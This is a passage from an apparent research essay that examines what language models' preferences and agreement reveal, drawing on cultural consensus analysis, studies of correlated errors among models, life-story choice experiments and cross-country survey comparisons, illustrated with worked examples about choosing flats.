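The models agreed most on their strongest and weakest preferences. Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, and all 20 avoided requests for recommendations and ethical judgements. Among the professional tasks, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. But for some pairs of models, the industry rankings were nearly uncorrelated or even slightly negatively correlated.

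The low correlations for single questions and tasks are partly due to noise. Each question was compared with only nine others and each task with only eight, and each model apparently judged each pair just once, so two runs of the same model would produce somewhat different rankings. Without a repeat run, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 0.46 and 1 reflects real differences between the models.

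Position bias also adds noise to the rankings. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two otherwise equally attractive professional tasks, its odds of taking the one listed first were 257 to 1. The researchers randomised the order and estimated the bias separately, which keeps it from favouring any particular task. But when a model nearly always takes the first option, its choices reveal very little about which tasks it prefers, so its ranking is imprecise and will correlate poorly with other models' rankings.

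The position bias was much smaller on average in the models that reasoned before choosing. Reasoning also complicates the comparison between models, because the researchers left it on in some and off in others. Strong models tended to rank the industries like other strong models, and weak models like other weak ones. Eight of the ten strongest models could reason before answering, compared with three of the ten weakest, so reasoning could explain part of this pattern.

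More capable models also had stronger preferences, with predicted probabilities further from 50 percent. Preference strength had a correlation with a general capability index of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for tasks. A more capable model would therefore get more extreme scores than a less capable one even if both ranked everything in the same order. This doesn't affect rank correlations, but anyone comparing the scores directly would mistake a difference in preference strength for a difference in what the models prefer.

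To measure inconsistency, Wang and colleagues counted cycles, in which a model prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More capable models had fewer cycles among the questions (correlation −0.67). When models with a strong position bias were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for tasks, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the figures for all models because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. The cause matters for recovering a decision structure, though, because averaging over both orders of the options can remove a position bias but can't repair contradictory priorities.

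The study also shows a problem with comparing models on attributes that someone has to judge. The researchers estimated how features such as obscenity or an unwelcome honest answer affected each model's choices, mostly using that model's own labels. If a feature affects two models differently, they may weigh it differently or may have labelled different questions as having it. The 20 sets of labels agreed moderately, at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The effects calculated with each model's own labels correlated at 0.64 with those calculated with the most common label, so the choice of labels matters. Investigators comparing decision structures should use one set of labels for all models.

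Wang and colleagues compare rankings but don't test how well one model's scores predict another model's choices. Their design would allow that test, because all 20 models saw the same pairs. The agreement they found may be specific to these kinds of choices. When models could write about anything, 84 percent of the essays were contemplative, but when they had free time with a terminal and web access, what they did differed considerably between models.

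### Estimating shared answers from agreement

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a method for anthropologists who know neither the answers to their questions nor how well informed each respondent is. Consensus analysis estimates both from the pattern of agreement among respondents. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the test-takers' answers. If people who know an answer give the same one, and people who don't know it guess, those who agree most with everyone else probably know the most.

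The method rests on several assumptions:

- There is one set of shared answers.
- Respondents answer independently, so their errors are unrelated.
- A respondent is equally likely to know the answer to each question.
- A respondent who doesn't know the answer picks each option with equal probability.

In the yes/no version, a respondent's score is the probability of knowing the shared answer. Two respondents with scores s₁ and s₂ both know it with probability s₁ × s₂, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time:

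agreement = s₁ × s₂ + ½ × (1 − s₁ × s₂)

Solving for the product gives the correction for guessing:

s₁ × s₂ = 2 × agreement − 1

Two respondents who both guess between two options agree half the time, so the correction maps an agreement of 0.5 to zero. With k options, the right-hand side becomes (k × agreement − 1) / (k − 1).

Suppose models A, B and C each give a yes-or-no recommendation on the same 200 flats. A and B agree on 86 percent, A and C on 77 percent, and B and C on 74 percent. The corrected values are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's score, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so A scores 0.9. B then scores 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and C scores 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6.

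The scores also determine how much each model's answer counts towards the shared one. A respondent with score s gives the shared answer with probability (1 + s) / 2, which is 0.95 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.80 for C, or odds of 19, 9 and 4 to 1. If A says yes to a flat and the others say no, the odds in favour of yes are 19 / (9 × 4), or about 0.53, so the probability that the shared answer is no is about 65 percent.

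### When two models share their errors

In the example, A departs from the shared answers on 10 of the 200 flats and B on 20. If their errors are independent, on average they are both wrong on one flat, which gives the agreement of 86 percent. Now suppose A and B have overlapping training data and are both wrong on nine flats. Each still departs from the shared answers as often as before, but they now agree on 188 flats, or 94 percent. Model C and its agreement with the others stay the same.

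| | Agreement of A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Shared errors | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

The method has taken the agreement between A and B as evidence of knowledge, so the two models with shared errors now look better informed and the independent model looks worse. This also changes the recovered answers. If A answers yes and both others answer no, the shared answer now comes out as yes, with a probability of about 88 percent.

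With three respondents, the three pairwise agreement rates determine the three scores exactly, so no data are left over to reveal the problem. A's score would rise above the maximum of 1 only if A and B agreed 95 percent of the time. Ten models produce 45 agreement rates for ten scores, so a pair that agrees far more than its scores predict stands out. But if most of the models share their errors, those errors dominate the estimate, and the data can still fit a single set of shared answers very well.

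The assumption about guessing is also doubtful for language models. Several models that choose the first flat listed whenever they have no preference will agree without sharing any criterion. An investigator should therefore combine each model's answers to both orderings of the flats before measuring agreement.

*Cultural consensus theory* (2007) explains that the theory's formal model handles only categorical answers, and that an informal version gets similar information with fewer assumptions. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes a later model that handles answers on a continuous scale. It estimates how widely each respondent spreads ratings, which would suit the economic ratings of GPT-4o and Haiku. It also allows more than one set of shared answers, which would be useful if some AI models reject every distant flat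 and others trade distance against rent, because a single consensus would combine the two rules into one that no AI model follows.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the informal approach to ten language models answering survey questions about values. They note that a high score means closeness to the majority pattern and should not be taken as better cultural knowledge. Six prompts per model produced 60 sets of answers, but these are far from 60 independent respondents. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and two are versions of Llama 3, so a strong consensus could partly reflect agreement among the Qwen models.

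### How often models make the same mistakes

Shared errors are easiest to measure on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42 percent on the larger one. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced 33 and 13 percent.

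Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, design. Overlapping training data could explain this, but so could questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which independent respondents would also tend to choose.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that helps separate these explanations. The researchers ran each model five times on a set of difficult science questions and paired every run of one model with every run of another. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer C in three runs, the other gives C in three runs and the wrong answer D in one, and the remaining runs are correct. Both give the same wrong answer in nine of the 25 pairings, and at least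 one is wrong in 23, so the shared failure rate is 9 / 23, or 39 percent. The researchers compare such rates with the rates they would expect from how often each model is wrong and how often the remaining models' wrong answers match on that question. A tempting wrong answer alone can't explain a rate above this baseline.

A majority vote may help little when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the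 vote provided no way to tell which one.

Forecasts show the same pattern, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers may have been in the training data. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces error variance by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent.

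For comparison, the researchers cite correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. A fair comparison would require people to answer the same 568 questions.

Subjective decisions have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and defined a model's error as its deviation from a human rating. These errors correlated at about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. But an odd human rating would make all the models deviate from it together, which would raise the correlation.

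### What agreement can establish

If 20 models recommend the same flat, a tenant will probably get the same advice from any of them. For a job applicant, such agreement may matter more than whether the models are right. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly assigned model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the models' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

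Agreement is much weaker evidence that the recommendation is good. Twenty models that learned from similar texts may provide little more evidence than one or two independent opinions. Agreement also doesn't establish that the models use the same decision structure, since a cutoff rule and a weighing rule can pick the same flat from nearly every ordinary pair. Disagreement is often more informative. If a question has one right answer, two models that disagree can't both be right, and if it is a matter of priorities, the disagreement shows where their priorities differ.

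An investigator who still wants to use consensus analysis on models should include some questions with known answers and count how often each pair of models makes the same mistake. It also helps to re-estimate the scores with only one model from each company. A large change suggests that related models had been inflating one another's scores, but a small change doesn't rule out inflation, because the most accurate models share many errors even across companies.

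## What the answers can show without shared social learning

An anthropologist who interviews twenty tenants about how they chose their flats may go on to describe how tenants in that city choose. Twenty interviews with a language model describe a single network, and whether they also reveal anything about tenants depends on how the model learned to decide.

### From a few interviews to a whole community

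Suppose tenants in the city avoid flats above bars. Newcomers pick this up from friends and colleagues. If a tenant rents above a bar anyway, visitors comment on it. Tenants also agree that a "quiet" flat is one where they can sleep with the window open, because they have used the word with one another about the same flats.

Under these conditions, one experienced tenant's account is evidence about the other tenants. It draws on things they also learned and uses words the way they do, and other people would have corrected it if it were far off. The anthropologist can therefore generalise from a few interviews, much as a linguist can learn much of a language from a few speakers.

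Anthropologists disagree about which of these conditions makes knowledge cultural. Roy D'Andrade stressed correction, where other people in the group penalise ignorance or misuse of the knowledge. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, stressed learning, and counted a belief as cultural if a person learned it from others, even if few people hold it.

### Aunger's objection

Aunger argued that agreement among people is poor evidence that they learned a shared system. One of his examples is the classification of foods as "hot" or "cold", which goes back to Hippocrates's theory of bodily humours. James Boster and Susan Weller asked Americans, who have no such system, to classify foods this way. The Americans agreed with one another as much as members of a group that does have the system. They apparently relied on what they knew about spicy foods and about which dishes people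 serve warm.

People can also learn beliefs from others and still disagree about them. Studies of groups that classify foods by humours have consistently found too little agreement to call the beliefs a consensus. Yet people must have learned the system from others, because hardly anyone would invent it alone.

Aunger also tested consensus analysis on interviews about food avoidance with 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He repeated the analysis after leaving out the youngest people, choosing different questions or coding the answers differently. Each version produced a significantly different set of shared beliefs. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group varied almost as much as samples from different groups. He admits that some of these changes break the unwritten rules of the method, so the results may vary less in ordinary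 use.

Some consensus analysts had already accepted part of this. Boster wrote in 1991 that people can agree without passing information to one another, and that consensus analysis may even work best when they reach the same answers independently. On that view, the method estimates the shared answers, however people came to share them. In *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge*, Gatewood (2012) likewise limits the method to measuring how much knowledge people share and how that knowledge is spread among them. He recommends combining it with close analysis of interviews, which identifies the model people reason with.

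This defends the method as a measure of agreement but doesn't refute Aunger's main point. As Gatewood explains, a strong pattern of agreement follows if the method's assumptions hold, including a single common culture, but the pattern doesn't guarantee a common culture. An anthropologist has to investigate separately how people came to agree, for example by watching parents correct their children. For a language model, that means examining its training.

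### Learning, correction and words in a language model

A model learns from text, much of it written by people who took part in what they describe. If it picked up a dislike of flats above bars from tenants' forum posts, that rule has a social origin, which partly meets Aunger's definition. But forum posts leave out whatever their writers took for granted.

Training also corrects the model, because people rate its answers. But raters see a recommendation for a flat without ever living there, so their ratings reward advice that reads well, which may differ from advice that tenants would still endorse after moving in. Unlike a friend who hears complaints about a noisy flat they recommended, the model doesn't change how it recommends flats unless its developer trains it further.

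A model can talk about quiet flats as fluently as any tenant. Fluent talk is a weak sign of shared knowledge, even among people. In *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus*, Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues gave readers short transcripts of museum visitors explaining sports and asked whether a third speaker was more like an expert or a novice. People were right 54 percent of the time, GPT-4 58 percent and GPT-3.5 50 percent, which is chance.

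Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that such models pass on human knowledge without being agents who take part in human life. They compare the models to writing, libraries and markets. A price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though the market has no goals of its own. People, by contrast, act in a changing world, revise their beliefs when things go wrong and form new goals. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the answers. *AI as Social Technology* restates the position and calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

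A rival view holds that text and feedback contain enough of human practice to ground a model's answers. Novels, obituaries and forum threads about career regrets are full of judgements about which lives are enviable and which sacrifices are worth making. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) propose that a model can extract these judgements, perhaps in enough detail to recover the rate at which people trade income for a longer life, but they do not claim that the model understands them.

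The two positions partly agree. A market price is also evidence of what buyers want, so Farrell and colleagues can accept that a model's choices often match people's. But they expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. The testable disagreement is about how precise the match is and how far it extends.

### Choosing between life stories

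Abdel Haq and colleagues found the strongest evidence for the rival view. They wrote 28 stories of completed lives and varied each protagonist's income, age at death and year of death. Some versions added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. American participants read pairs of these stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, once answering immediately and once after reasoning. The researchers had not yet published any results, so it couldn't have copied them.

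The percentages below are calculated from the published correlations and regression coefficients.

| | American participants | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random participant | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Income given up for a longer life, compared with participants | | 45% more | 127% more |
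| Income given up to avoid hardship at work, compared with participants | | 31% less | 75% more |

The model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this just by picking the option most people prefer. If 80 percent of people prefer one of two lives, two random people agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 80 percent of the time. People also answer less consistently than the model. After allowing for both effects, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's true preference in 86 percent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 percent when it reasoned first. The standard errors are about 12 points, so the true rates could be well below these figures.

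The model also valued whole life stories much as people did. When the researchers expressed the value of each of the 28 stories in terms of income, a one-unit difference in people's values corresponded to a difference of 1.00 units in the model's immediate answers and 1.28 units in its answers after reasoning. Neither figure differs significantly from 1.

The match with the participants was looser for single attributes. Reasoning improved the prediction of choices but moved the trade-offs further from the participants', and the difference in the value placed on a longer life is too large to attribute to chance. The trade-offs in the immediate answers could be the same as the participants', but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Story order also affected the immediate answers five times as much as it affected the participants, and in the opposite direction.

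These results support conclusions about Americans in general, not about particular people. Telling the model a participant's age, gender and family situation, and even their answers to eight questions about attitudes, did not meaningfully improve the results. American lives are also a favourable test, because so much has been written about them. The researchers prompted the model to act as a person choosing a life, and it may follow a different rule when it advises a user.

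### Survey answers in ten countries

Values are harder to reproduce across countries. Pothugunta and Lalor compared the 60 sets of model answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, across ten countries and 12 topics. The prompts named the country whose views the models should represent. For each country and topic, they ran one consensus analysis on the people's answers and another on the models' answers.

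They then compared the share of questions on which the two consensus answers matched, after rounding, and the strength of the consensus, measured by how much of the pattern of agreement a single factor explains. The table gives averages for four topics. The five more diverse countries are Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, and the five less diverse ones are Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

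| Topic | Matching answers, more diverse | Matching answers, less diverse | Models' consensus minus people's, more diverse | Models' consensus minus people's, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +16.7 points | +17.6 points |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +22.8 points | +12.1 points |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +20.2 points | +15.0 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −3.1 points | −30.5 points |

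On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the majority's answers but agreed with one another more than people do. A researcher who relied on them would learn what most people think but underestimate how many disagree. On science and technology, the models agreed strongly with one another, but their answers mostly differed from people's. Aunger's objection applies here in another form, because a researcher who had only the models' answers would see a convincing consensus and wrongly attribute it to people.

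Across all 12 topics, the consensus answers matched on about half the questions, and the models' consensus was stronger in 18 of the 24 averages. Part of that extra strength may come from counting each model's six sets of answers as separate respondents. The matching measure is also strict, because averages of 2.4 and 2.6 round to different answers. Neither problem explains why answers on religion matched so much better than those on science and technology. Pothugunta and Lalor suggest that lived experience is hard for models to reproduce, which would fit the poor results on happiness, though their data can't show the cause.

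### Two names for the same money

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether models understand what a person's choice reveals. They told two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, about two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. In one experiment, they told the models that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. These people gave up money to get Tenits, so they evidently liked Tenits.

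In another experiment, people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits, because 12 is more money. Each model then chose between a guaranteed amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. Other runs swapped the names.

In both experiments, the models favoured the currency that people had chosen, and to a similar degree. In its written answers to the second experiment, GPT-4o always concluded that people preferred that currency. In the first experiment, the models followed people's preference less often when doing so cost more. They followed it in 37.5 percent of runs when the certain amount was 10, and in 17.0 percent when it was 5, half the lottery's value.

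A tenant who had learned from others how to choose a flat would probably notice that someone who took the larger flat at the same rent had revealed nothing about the neighbourhood. But the experiment doesn't show that people do better on this task, because the researchers describe no human comparison group. Both prompts also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which encourages the reader to infer a preference.

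In further experiments on loss aversion, both models gave losses more weight after reading that participants in an experiment had done so. The effect was almost the same whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. GPT-4o also followed research papers that described loss aversion as a bias. After reading one paper's abstract, which reported that people weighted losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, it weighted them 1.79 times as heavily, compared with 1.09 times without a paper. But the prompt had told it to answer using only the information provided, so it may just have followed instructions.

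These experiments put reports of human behaviour into the prompt, so they don't show how a model learned from such reports in training. They suggest that if an interviewer mentions that most tenants care about daylight, the model may repeat that preference in its answers.

### Does a word mean the same in every task?

If tenants share the meaning of "quiet", that meaning should stay roughly the same whether they describe a flat, compare two or choose one. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this kind of stability with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed features of each item. One group of Americans chose which of two items was more like a third, and another rated the similarity of every pair.

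From each task, the researchers calculated how far apart the 30 items were in meaning. For people, the distances from one task accounted for 72 to 96 percent of the variation in the distances from another, despite the different languages and countries. GPT-3 and the other language models matched people fairly closely within single tasks, but each model's results differed more from task to task than people's did. A model could therefore match people in an interview and still use its words differently when making a choice.

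GPT-3 is several generations old, and later work gives a more favourable picture. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations of concepts from inside Llama 3 70B to predict people's similarity judgements, categories and ratings of particular features. These representations matched human categories more closely than older word representations did. One set of internal representations can therefore support several human-like judgements, but this doesn't establish that the model's answers are equally consistent.

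*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports 35,000 similarity judgements from each of 77 models, but judgements from a single type of task can't reveal a change between tasks, however many are collected. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) has a more useful design for this purpose because it compares human judgements with both a model's internal representations and its answers to prompts.

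### When the format changes the culture

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether models have stable cultural values to compare with people's. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions. Then they reversed the answer options, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two studies that used different formats could therefore match the same model to different countries.

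They also found that GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to say whose lives mattered more, but chose a neutral option in every comparison once they added one. As in the dilemmas about values, much of the apparent preference came from forcing a choice.

Prompting the models to answer as people from a particular country did not make their answers match people's. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the distance between the models' answers and people's was on average 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people in different countries. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. Averaging probably explains part of the gap, because two countries' average answers tend to be closer together than two individual sets of answers.

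Models and people share some kinds of instability. Khan and colleagues borrowed their format changes from research on human surveys, and they compared the resulting shifts in models' answers with differences between countries, not with shifts in people's answers. When they grouped countries by only a few of the six cultural dimensions, the groups bore almost no relation to those based on all six, in both human and model data. An anthropologist who generalised about people from a handful of topics would be misled in the same way.

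Other studies have reached different conclusions about how stable models' values are. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that groups of models from different cultures show trends similar to those of people from the same cultures, even when the language of the prompt changes. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which tested ten models in 11 languages, found that both the language and an explicit cultural perspective changed the answers. The life-story results are also hard to explain as just noise, because they average over thousands of choices with randomly varied details. This averaging removes many effects that can dominate a single survey question.

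### Conclusions about the model and about people

An investigator can recover a model's decision structure without assuming shared social learning. If a surrogate predicts the model's recommendations for new flats, and changing a flat's daylight changes those recommendations, both results hold however the model learned to respond to daylight. The same is true of results from tests that alter the model's activations. Such results are enough for a company that runs a property website and wants to know what its assistant will recommend.

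Using the model to learn about tenants requires the assumption of shared social learning. The model's willingness to accept €100 more rent for daylight doesn't show that tenants would accept it too, and the model's explanation can't establish why tenants care about daylight. Interviewing twenty models won't fix this, because their agreement may come from shared training text. The interviews can still suggest questions for tenants, such as whether they would pay extra for a bright kitchen.

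Changing the task shows whether the model uses a criterion across tasks or only for one kind of question. The investigator can ask the model to recommend a flat, to advise a friend against one and to rank five listings by how quiet they are, each time in a fresh context. If daylight matters only when the model recommends a flat, the investigator should limit the rule about daylight to recommendations. If the ranking by quiet doesn't match the noise levels that affect the model's choices, the word "quiet" in the interview refers to something other than what the choice experiment measured.

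Unfamiliar cases test the prediction that models do worst where there is little text to learn from. The investigator might invent a building where the tenants take turns running the heating, then ask both the model and real tenants to choose between flats there. The tenants' answers are essential because a case can be hard for people as well as for the model. In each pair in the invented results below, 80 percent of tenants prefer the same flat.

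| | Ordinary flats | Unfamiliar flats |
|---|---|---|
| Two tenants agree | 68% | 68% |
| The model agrees with a random tenant | 77% | 56% |
| The model picks the majority's flat | 95% | 60% |
| The surrogate predicts the model | 85% | 84% |

Tenants agree with one another as much as before, so they evidently share a way of handling the new building, but the model's answers no longer match it. The surrogate still predicts the model almost as well, so the account of how the model decides still holds, although the claim about tenants does not. If agreement among the tenants had also fallen, the investigator would have had less reason to attribute the mismatch to the model.

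People from the domain can also supply some of the correction that the model never received. For the flats, the investigator should recruit people who have recently rented in the city and record their choices before showing them the model's. These renters can then mark the recommendations they would talk a friend out of and explain why. The investigator should mix in unlabelled recommendations from other tenants, since tenants correct one another too. If the renters reject the model's advice much more often than other tenants' advice, their reasons may reveal a criterion missing from the text, such as which streets fill with delivery vans early in the morning.
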